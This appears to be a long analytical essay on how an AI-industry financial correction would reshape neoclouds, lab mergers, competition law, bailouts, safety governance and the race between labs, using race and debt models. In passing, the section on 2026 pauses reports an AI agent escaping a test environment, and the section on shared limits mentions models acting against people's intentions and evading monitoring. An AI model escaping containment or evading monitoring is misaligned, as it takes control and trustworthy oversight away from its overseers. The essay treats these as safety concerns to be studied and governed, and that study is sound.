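A neocloud that can't repay a chip-backed loan may lose its chips to the lender. The lender usually doesn't want to run a data centre, so it will look for a buyer. The best offer will often come from a hyperscaler, because hyperscalers can borrow at lower rates than neoclouds. Suppose some used chips will earn $130 million a year, after running costs, for three more years. A hyperscaler that borrows at 6% can pay up to $347 million for them without losing money, but a neocloud that borrows at 15% can pay only $297 million.

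Lenders already favour neoclouds with rich customers. Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, compares CoreWeave's recent loans. In March CoreWeave borrowed at 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate. Its later loans, for broadly the same chips, cost 4.5 and 5.5 points above the benchmark, and the customers behind the newest one have weak credit ratings or none. In a slump, a neocloud that has no hyperscaler as a customer may therefore be bought by one.

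Nscale, the British neocloud, could be one of these. Its debt rose from $79 million to $5.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and it lost $1.69 billion on revenue of $307.5 million, according to *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $44.6 billion of compute from it, but the campus that would supply it needs at least $30 billion more. In November, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Nscale had no committed financing for the project. Nscale's planned stock market listing would raise up to $3 billion. If lenders refused the rest, a richer company could buy the site cheaply and try to take over Anthropic's contract.

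### Labs that sell themselves or lose their staff

OpenAI has been raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which almost no company could afford. If that valuation fell 80%, OpenAI would cost $250 billion, about as much as Nvidia earns in a year at its latest pace. The buyer would also take on OpenAI's compute contracts.

A cloud company has an advantage in buying a lab it supplies, because some of the lab's future payments are due to that company anyway. If Google bought Anthropic, the $121.3 billion that Anthropic has promised Google would become a transfer within one company. But Google would still have to honour Anthropic's $110 billion contract with Amazon.

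A larger company can also hire a lab's staff without taking on the lab's contracts. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a lab that made a chatbot called Pi, and paid the company about $650 million, mostly to license its technology. Inflection survived but stopped competing with the leading labs. Such deals would be easier in a correction, when a lab's employees hold shares that have lost much of their value. The lab's landlords and lenders would keep their claims on it, but it would have few employees left to earn the money it owes.

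### Suppliers that turn credit into ownership

Nvidia owns over 5% of Nscale in non-voting shares, supplies its chips, and may also lend to it, according to 杨 (2026) in *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%*. Dina reported that Nvidia has committed $2 billion to Nscale's latest convertible financing. Nvidia can convert the notes into shares if Nscale does well, and it has a claim as a creditor if Nscale goes bankrupt. Creditors often end up owning a company that can't repay them.

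Nscale has given Nvidia a second set of warrants as part of their lease guarantee deal. Nvidia can exercise these only if Nscale defaults on a lease that Nvidia has guaranteed.

As an invented example, suppose a neocloud has 75 million shares and such a warrant lets its guarantor buy 25 million new ones for almost nothing after a default. The neocloud stops paying for one site, and the guarantor pays the landlord $500 million. If the rest of the neocloud is worth $2 billion after its debts, the guarantor's 25% stake is worth $500 million and covers the whole payment. If the neocloud has collapsed, the guarantor gets shares in a bankrupt company.

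The warrants are therefore most useful when a neocloud is in trouble at one site but otherwise sound. They also discourage its owners from abandoning a lease they could afford, because the owners would then lose part of the company. In a correction, several such defaults could make a chipmaker a large shareholder in its own customers without bidding for them. The chipmaker wouldn't necessarily control those customers, since it may hold non-voting shares, as Nvidia does in Nscale now.

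### The mergers after the telecom crash

The weakest telecom carriers sold for very little. IDT, another phone company, bought Winstar's business in December 2001 for about $42.5 million. At the time, Winstar owed $700 million to Lucent alone. The investor Carl Icahn bought up the debt of XO, a carrier with a large fibre network, and owned most of the company when it left bankruptcy in January 2003.

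The biggest mergers took longer. SBC, one of the regional companies created by the break-up of AT&T's monopoly, bought AT&T in November 2005 and took its name. Verizon bought MCI, the former WorldCom, two months later. By the end of 2006, the new AT&T had also bought BellSouth, and three companies owned the local networks that had belonged to seven in 1984. But most of that reduction had happened before the crash.

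A change in the rules also contributed. New carriers could rent the local companies' networks at low regulated prices until court rulings and regulators ended much of this in 2004 and 2005. The old AT&T stopped seeking household customers in 2004, before SBC bought it. The crash weakened rivals, but better rules might have kept more of them in business.

Strong competition for home phone service returned after about five to eight years, mostly from cable television companies. By 2009, Comcast was the third-largest home phone provider in the United States. It didn't need to raise money for a new network, because it already had wires into homes and income from television.

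AI could recover faster, because a new lab can rent chips and hire experienced people. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, and within about three years its models were among the best. But they did this while investors were eager to fund labs. After a correction, new frontier competitors would probably take three to six years to appear, and many would come from companies with other sources of income, as Comcast did. These are guesses, and a cheaper way to train models could make the wait much shorter.

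### Which labs could last two years?

The table ranks five labs by their ability to keep training leading models for two years if they could raise almost no outside money. The last column is a judgement.

| Rank | Lab | Revenue | Cash or parent | Main commitments | Chance of lasting two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google DeepMind | Alphabet: over $400bn in 2025 | Alphabet | Alphabet: $707bn of purchase and supply contracts | Almost certain |
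| 2 | Meta | About $200bn in 2025 | Meta's advertising business | Up to $68bn of losses on data-centre ventures | Almost certain, if Meta keeps paying |
| 3 | Anthropic | $17.0bn in the third quarter of 2026 | About $249bn in cash | $895bn for compute and infrastructure | Very likely |
| 4 | xAI | Small beside the other four | SpaceX | Unclear | Likely, if SpaceX keeps paying |
| 5 | OpenAI | $10bn in the third quarter of 2026 | Perhaps $88bn in cash | Over $665bn for chips and data centres | About even, unless suppliers ease their terms |

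Alphabet could fix its recent cash shortfall by building fewer data centres. Google also uses its models in search and many other products, so it has strong reasons to keep DeepMind going. Meta can afford its lab too. The $68 billion, which Feeley took from Meta's latest quarterly filing, is the most Meta could lose on ventures it doesn't fully own. But Meta sells advertising, and in a slump its shareholders might ask why it needs to train leading models.

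Anthropic has no parent company, so it depends on its savings. Nearly half of that money is the roughly $118 billion it raised in November (Anthropic, 2026). About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the first year. If twice that amount fell due in the second year, Anthropic could pay for both years with no revenue and have about $37 billion left for salaries and other expenses.

Beyond two years, Anthropic's position is less secure. Tully (2026) found in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company couldn't cancel 70% by value of the $630 billion of contracts he examined. Anthropic is also starting to buy some of its own chips, which uses more cash up front. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. However, Tully calculated that Anthropic took in about $3.45 billion more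 cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, so it is close to funding itself.

OpenAI's savings are harder to estimate because it is still private. It raised $122 billion in March and another $11 billion in November, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Subtracting the $45 billion it expects to burn in 2026 leaves $88 billion. This assumes investors have paid in full, and ignores any money OpenAI had at the start of the year. At the 2026 rate, the $88 billion would last just under two years.

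OpenAI's burn rate could rise or fall. Its revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026), but its operating loss also increased, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). The bills for its $665 billion of commitments (over $1 trillion by other counts) will also grow as new data centres open. Its suppliers would still have good reason to ease its terms before its money ran out.

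The last two places could easily be the other way round. SpaceX has its rocket and satellite internet businesses to support xAI, and its stock market debut in June was the largest ever. It also earns money by renting compute to Anthropic. But it is spending heavily, and it could decide that renting chips to other labs is a better business than training its own models.

Younger labs with little revenue would rank below all five. Many would have to sell, accept a hiring deal or give up on training leading models.

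### Cheap chips, open models and Chinese labs

If a neocloud fails, whoever buys its chips at a low price can rent them out for less. Rental prices have already changed a lot. According to Feeley, renting an Nvidia H100 chip cost about $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 and $1.70 in October 2025, though the first price is for immediate use and the second is for a one-year contract. On a comparable basis, the price fell about 57%. By March 2026 the contract price had risen to $2.35.

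Cheap chips would help companies that run or adapt existing models more than those trying to build the best ones. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) notes that in April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected training a leading model to cost $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. If the price of renting chips halved, a lab that had needed $10 billion of compute would still need $5 billion while investors were frightened.

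Open-weight models also make it easier for small companies to compete. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so anyone can download and run it. If the developer goes bankrupt, its customers can keep using the model on rented chips. This protects competition among companies that sell AI services. It does less for competition at the frontier, because someone still has to pay for the next model, and a developer short of money might stop giving its models away.

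Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese labs, whose funding is mostly separate, so a collapse of Nvidia's customer financing would do them little direct harm. Alibaba can pay for its models from its shopping and cloud computing businesses, and the hedge fund High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's early work. But the Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and those shares would probably fall if American AI shares did. Even so, a correction that removed one or two American labs would leave several Chinese ones.

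### Competition law

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. By then the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion, according to the FTC's announcement. The staff had used the agency's power to demand private documents, so they could see terms that outsiders couldn't.

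The FTC staff found that the cloud companies had received large stakes in the labs and some rights to a share of their revenue. Some agreements also gave the cloud companies exclusive or preferential treatment, consultation rights or board seats. The labs had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud, which the staff called "circular spending". The staff also found that the agreements left open the possibility that the cloud companies would buy the labs outright.

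The staff worried that these partnerships could make it hard for a lab to change cloud supplier and could give its partner confidential information about the lab's models, costs and customers. In a correction, a lab tied to one cloud company would have one obvious buyer, and that buyer would already know how badly the lab needed money. Anthropic now rents from several companies, so it would have a better chance of getting competing offers.

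The report is a weak barrier to mergers because it expressed the views of staff and did not find that anyone had broken the law. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), from a US law firm, describes the report's significance as uncertain after the change of administration.

American merger law also has an exception that could apply in a correction. A company may be able to buy a competitor that is about to fail if the competitor can't reorganise in bankruptcy and has tried in good faith to find a buyer who would do less harm to competition. A leading lab would have trouble proving this, because many companies would want its staff and models. It might also run out of cash during a long review, which makes a quick hiring deal more attractive. In 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring deal with Inflection counted as a merger it could investigate, but then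 cleared it.

### Would a government rescue them?

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a conference that she hoped the US government would help guarantee the financing of AI chips. After an outcry, she said OpenAI wasn't seeking a government backstop. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. A few days before Friar's remark, however, the company had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers, which would have subsidised the whole industry rather than rescued OpenAI.

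David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, answered that there would be no federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five leading labs and that others would replace any that failed. This is a good argument for letting a badly run lab fail, but it is weaker in a correction that hurts most labs at once.

By 2026 some people were arguing for public ownership. Feeley recounts that Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, told CNBC that labs could deal with their legal liability only by going to the government and saying "nationalise us, please". Karp was talking about the damage that AI might cause, so his argument would apply even to a profitable lab. Palantir sells software to the US government, which may make him readier than most executives to see the state as a solution.

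Feeley expects the government to rescue the lenders instead. He cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that data centres will need $1.5 trillion of outside financing through 2028, about $800 billion of it from private credit. He argues that when a large tenant leaves, the government won't let buildings it considers strategic sit idle, so it will end up backing their debt, as it did with mortgages after 2008.

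The weakness in this argument is that a data centre can keep running after its lenders lose money. Most of the telecom networks kept running under new owners who bought them cheaply. The government would have a stronger reason to step in if the losses threatened banks or life insurers, but the Fed considered the banks sound in November. Rescuing data centre owners would also be unpopular where voters already oppose data centres.

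The form of a rescue would affect how many companies remained. In 2008 the Fed lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns, which left one fewer competitor. General Motors stayed a separate company after the US Treasury took about 61% of it in 2009, and the Treasury sold its last shares in 2013. A merger would save a lab faster, but a public stake would keep it independent of its rivals and could give the government a say in its safety decisions. The Trump administration took about a tenth of Intel in August 2025, which shows that it is willing to own shares in a technology company.

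### What a cloud owner would mean for safety

Having fewer independent labs would not necessarily slow the race, but it would give cloud companies' boards more of the decisions about safety. Anthropic currently has unusual protection against such outside control. According to Mowshowitz, its founders hold a special Class F share that will let them largely run the company indefinitely. If enough of them leave, control passes to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked suited to general oversight but not specifically to AI safety, and he noted that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

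These arrangements make a hostile takeover very difficult while Anthropic can pay its bills. They would do much less in a bankruptcy, where creditors come before shareholders and a judge has to approve any sale. The same is true of the OpenAI Foundation's control over OpenAI.

A cloud company can also weaken a lab's board without buying anything. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The board could legally dismiss him, but it couldn't stop the staff from moving to a company with plenty of chips and money.

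DeepMind is the best example of a lab inside a larger company. Google promised DeepMind's founders an ethics board when it bought the lab in 2014, and they later spent years negotiating for more independence. Google ended those talks in 2021 without granting it. DeepMind has still kept a safety team and published a good deal of safety research. A rich parent can also pay for that work through a slump, when an independent lab might have to cut it by a third or more.

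A takeover of an AI lab would make cuts to safety spending harder to see. Anthropic now has to publish quarterly accounts and explain its main risks to investors, but DeepMind's budget is a small part of Alphabet's. The lab's safety staff would also lose some power to delay a model, because a delay might hold up the parent's search engine, office software or cloud service too.

A lab could ask for safety protections as a condition of the sale, such as a minimum safety budget, an outside board that could block a release, and the right to publish safety research. DeepMind's experience suggests that a general promise of an ethics board isn't enough. The contract would have to specify who could enforce the terms after the sale. These terms will be much easier to get while the lab still has enough money to refuse the offer.

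## Would a correction slow the race between labs?

A correction would probably slow AI progress, mostly because labs would get less new compute than they had planned. It could also change how much risk each lab accepts to stay ahead of its rivals. Slower progress wouldn't necessarily make labs more cautious, since a lab that can afford only half as many experiments may still rush to release what it has.

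### How much would less new compute slow progress?

Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales fell, labs and cloud companies would still have the chips they already own. Suppose chipmakers sold 100 units of computing power this year, after years of 2.5-fold annual growth. They would have sold about 167 units in total. If sales halved next year, that total would still rise by 30%, to 217, assuming no chips wore out. If sales instead grew 2.5-fold again, it would rise by 150%.

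Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to turn this into a pace of progress. They measure progress by a model's time horizon, the length of software task (in skilled human time) that it completes half the time. In their model, the time horizon depends on "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The efficiency, A, improves through experiments that need compute of their own, E:

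dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. A shortage of compute therefore slows progress in two ways, through smaller training runs and fewer experiments. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

They checked part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family share algorithms but differ in compute. More compute lengthened the time horizon at a similar rate in both families, though the gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models. They acknowledge that two families is thin evidence.

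If growth in labs' research compute slowed from 150% a year to 30%, time horizons would take about three and a half times as long to double, because growth of 30% is about 29% as fast on a logarithmic scale. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months and that public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. Models would reach tasks that take a working month (about 167 hours) in the autumn of 2027 at that pace, or in the summer of 2029 at the slower one.

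Whitfill and colleagues expected AI to be able to do month-long tasks in 2029 if the trend up to 2025 continued, and in 2033 if OpenAI's compute grew only as fast as the company projected. Progress has been so much faster since then that a severe slump starting now might only return it to the older trend.

The slowdown would be worse in a lab that also moved chips from research to paying customers. If a lab's compute grows by 30% but the share it gives to research falls from 50% to 38%, its researchers have no more compute than before.

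### Why progress wouldn't stop

Researchers keep finding better algorithms even with a fixed amount of compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year. If experimental compute stopped growing and each further year of experiments added the same absolute amount of efficiency (β = 1 in the formula), algorithms would improve about 2.3-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.4-fold in the third.

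AI systems that do research could keep the pace higher than this. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicted that limits on compute would slow progress somewhat, but also that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. Public models now have time horizons that long. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is helping to build its successors, which he calls recursive self-improvement. OpenAI expects AI systems to do "a significant fraction" of its research by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

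The figures partly support Amodei. Time horizons doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025 and now double about twice as fast, although growth in chip sales has slowed since 2023. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who also thought that a very large part of the recent acceleration came from using compute more efficiently. But the leading labs' compute has grown faster than the industry's, so it may explain more of the acceleration than one would infer from chip sales.

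Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility of a sudden supply of AI researchers. They assumed that research is limited by compute rather than labour, so the extra researchers would make no difference in their main model. That assumption is too pessimistic about automation, but AI researchers do need chips to run on. In a compute shortage, a lab would have to choose between running more agents and giving its existing agents more compute for experiments.

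A correction that halved chip sales would probably slow progress at the frontier by a third to two thirds for a year or two. That range is a judgement. The upper end is close to what the compute model implies, and the lower end assumes AI-led research makes up for much of the shortage.

### Does a slump store up a later jump?

Some people argue that slowing down only postpones progress. Algorithms keep improving while training runs stay small, so when funding returns, a lab can combine several years of new ideas with a much larger run. The resulting jump in capability could be more dangerous than steady progress, because nobody would have had a chance to study the models in between.

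The figures above give a rough size for this jump. Suppose a lab's compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year and its algorithms improve 3.5-fold, so its effective compute grows 8.75-fold. It then freezes its compute for two years and afterwards catches up at once on all the compute it missed:

| Time | Effective compute without a freeze | Effective compute with a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
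| After one year | 8.75 | 2.3 |
| After two years, before catching up | 77 | 3.5 |
| After two years, after catching up | 77 | 22 |

The jump from 3.5 to 22 is worth about ten months of normal progress, and it would happen as quickly as the lab could train a model. But the lab would still be about seven months behind where it would have been without the freeze, because it had run fewer experiments.

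In practice, a lab coming out of a slump probably couldn't catch up that fast. It would need six times as much compute, and chipmakers that had cut their orders for parts would take time to increase production. Developers would also have cancelled data centres. Some half-finished buildings might be ready quickly, but the chips to fill them wouldn't have been made yet.

The argument works better against a legal limit on training than against a slump, because a slump reduces the number of chips labs accumulate. If a law stopped large training runs for two years but let labs keep buying chips, a lab could stockpile them and use them all on the day the law expired.

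Whether a slowdown makes AI safer also depends on how people use the time. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks if labs used it to learn how to make models reliably follow human intentions. A correction would give labs some of that time, but they would also lose some of the people who could do this work.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition affects the risks that AI developers take. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

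In the model, the danger depends on the number of teams and three other factors. The first is enmity, which measures how much a team dislikes losing. At enmity 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at enmity 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The second is μ, which measures how widely teams differ in capability. When μ is high, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. The third is what teams know about their own and each other's capabilities.

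The mathematics is easiest when the teams know nothing. Each of n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team reduces its safety s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times the enmity e. But it also raises the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Each team chooses less safety when there are more teams, because a team that will probably lose anyway gives up little by being reckless.

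Suppose a correction reduces the number of teams from five to three, with μ set to 1:

| | Teams know nothing about capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Three teams, enmity 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |

The percentages are the chance of a disaster, and because they depend on numbers chosen for the example, only the comparisons between them are meaningful. Going from five teams to three makes the race safer in every column if nothing else changes. But if enmity, the teams' dread of losing, also doubles, the three survivors take more risk than the original five did. In this example, a rise in enmity from 0.5 to somewhere between 0.75 and 0.85 is enough to cancel the benefit of having fewer teams.

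Adding teams can even reduce the risk. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take full precautions and only weak ones take risks. A weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At μ = 6 and enmity 0.5, the risk is about 0.5% with five teams and 0.9% with three.

The model assumes a single race with a single winner, whereas labs release new AI systems every few months and several labs can do well. It also leaves out money, so a team can't go bankrupt. That omission matters most here, because a correction would change labs' finances well before it changed the number of labs.

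### When owners have little left to lose

Jensen and Meckling explained in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) why the owners of a company with a lot of debt may prefer risky projects. If a project succeeds, they keep whatever is left after paying the lenders. If it fails, the lenders bear most of the loss, because the owners can't lose more than they put in.

Say a lab can test its new model for another six months or release it immediately. (The numbers are invented.) If it tests the model, the lab will be worth $45 billion. If it releases now, it has a 40% chance of being worth $80 billion and a 60% chance of being worth $10 billion, for example because the model turns out to be unreliable and customers leave. Releasing now is the worse choice overall, since the average is only $38 billion. But the owners may see it differently:

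| Who gets the value | Test first | Release now, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Owners, if the lab owes $5bn | $40bn | $33bn |
| Owners, if the lab owes $50bn | $0 | $12bn |
| Lenders and suppliers, if the lab owes $50bn | $45bn | $26bn |

The owners of the lab with little debt would rather wait. The owners of the lab with $50 billion of debt would get nothing by waiting, so they would rather gamble, although gambling costs their creditors $19 billion on average. The table leaves out harm to the public. If the model caused far more damage than the lab could pay for, the victims would bear the rest.

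Long take-or-pay contracts have much the same effect here as debt. A lab that can't cover them needs a big success soon, and if it goes bankrupt, having been careful won't leave its shareholders any better off.

Banks try to prevent such gambles by limiting what a borrower can do, but a lab's suppliers may be less strict, as Lucent was with Winstar. However, a lab's executives don't think only about its share price. After a serious accident, they could lose their reputations and face legal trouble, and many of their employees would leave.

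In the race model, the finance argument is a reason for enmity to rise. If a lab will go bankrupt unless it gets ahead, a rival's success is about as bad for the lab's owners as a disaster at their own lab, which corresponds to an enmity of 1 (the last row of the race table).

### Fewer teams or desperate owners?

Which effect would dominate depends on whether a correction first removes labs or first weakens them. These are judgements for the four corrections considered earlier:

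| Correction | Effect on speed | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares fall | Slows progress a little | Little change, except at labs that must raise money soon |
| Credit closes to neoclouds and developers | Slows progress more each year as planned data centres fail to open | Slightly safer if small labs drop out |
| Another major lab fails | Slows progress for several months, then survivors can use its chips | More gambling in the first year, then fewer rivals make it safer |
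| Chip rents collapse | Slows progress least, because experiments become cheaper | More gambling at labs with expensive long contracts |

If only neoclouds and developers lose access to credit, most leading labs can still pay their bills, so few of their owners have a reason to gamble. The labs all get less compute than they planned, which slows them without changing who is ahead. This is probably the safest of the four scenarios.

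The failure of a major lab is more dangerous at first than it appears in a model of the race based on the number of teams. One fewer lab is competing, but a surviving lab with a year of cash left might release an AI model early to prove to nervous investors that it can still grow. If that lab raises new money or a rich company buys it, the pressure falls and the smaller number of rivals starts to matter more.

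If chip rents collapse, a lab with long contracts at the old prices might need a quick success. Its best chance of one would be to take a risk that a rival without such contracts wouldn't need to take.

### Pauses and promises in 2026

Labs had plenty of money for most of 2026, so their conduct is better evidence of the effects of competition than of a slump. In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. That decision was among the complaints in a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. In the race model, one reason such promises are hard to keep is that a lab that stops alone loses its chance of winning while the others continue.

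Financial pressure may have been part of the race by the autumn. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blamed "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". He pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. But the listing was nine months away when Anthropic changed its commitments, so the listing is weak evidence that investors caused the change.

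OpenAI was the lab burning more cash, yet it behaved more cautiously than the finance argument would predict. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved the alignment and monitoring of AI well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI paused training in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". However, it had enough cash for well over a year, so its owners still had a lot to lose.

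OpenAI and Anthropic both behaved less recklessly than the race model predicts. In that model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity. *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh 2026) gave the two companies' best models the same capability score, 174, in late November. With no lead, the race model predicts almost no precautions, but OpenAI had just shelved an AI model and Anthropic was about to delay one.

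Anthropic announced that delay on 30 November. It moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. At METR's pace, time horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones, and Amodei expects this wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

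The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. If a lab built a new frontier model every six months and made no other progress during the wait, a 14-day wait would slow it by about 8%, and a 60- to 90-day wait would slow it by 33% to 50%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, to $98.85, according to Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors viewed it, and Anthropic had just raised nearly $120 billion. A lab that needed to raise money in January would find it harder to delay its next model until then.

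### Limits that all labs would share

A shared limit would let each lab slow down without falling behind. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the White House in late September. The accord did little to slow anyone, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

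OpenAI proposed something stronger in November. Pachocki suggested that labs agree on common limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. His main measure was pretraining loss, also expressed as perplexity. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and a lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although he knew they would help competitors judge the company's progress.

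Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November, writing that every frontier lab should be willing to give up superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) rather than surrender human control. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

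Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures too and offered to work on shared measures, but gave three reasons why loss alone would make a poor limit.

Loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

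A lab could also change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining would encourage labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan therefore wants labs to also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

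These objections are good reasons to use several measures, but enforcement would still be a problem. To address this, Amodei proposes that every lab bring in outside evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do. He also warns that some kinds of coordination between competitors would be legally difficult without the government's help.

Sharing figures could affect the race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know more about each other often take more risks, because they may learn that a rival is close. At μ = 6 and enmity 0.5, the risk with three teams is about 1% if each knows only its own capability and 12% if they all know everything. But teams in the model can't make agreements. Labs that want to enforce a common limit have to share some information, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

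A correction would make a limit on training easier to accept, since a lab gives up little by agreeing not to train a model it can't afford. But it would also make the limit more tempting to break. A lab close to bankruptcy has the most to gain if a forbidden model succeeds, and a fine wouldn't deter owners who were about to lose everything anyway. Labs would therefore do better to agree on enforcement before a correction than during one.

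### The United States and China

American labs also have to consider rivals outside a domestic agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to keep its limits on chip exports while coordinating with China on safety. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems.

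A correction centred on Nvidia and its customers would probably slow American labs more than Chinese ones, whose funding is mostly separate. If a Chinese lab six months behind kept its normal pace while the American leader slowed to 29% of its own, the Chinese lab would catch up in a little over eight months.

A correction that slowed only American labs would be close to a worst case for the American lead. But Chinese labs learn from American models and research, so they would have less to copy if American labs slowed down. Cheap used chips would help Chinese labs only if American export rules allowed their sale. And if American AI shares crashed, Chinese investors would probably become more cautious too.

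Even a partial narrowing of the gap could make American labs less careful. In the race model, a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions when it knows how close its rival is. American officials might also respond to a slump by subsidising labs or loosening safety rules, arguing that the country must not fall behind. A domestic speed limit would then be especially hard to defend.

On the other hand, the US and Chinese governments might find it easier to agree on limits while neither country's labs could afford to go much faster. The White House has made a small start, which Amodei welcomes in his essay, by taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can help stop an accident from turning into a wider crisis, but it doesn't let either country check what the other is training.
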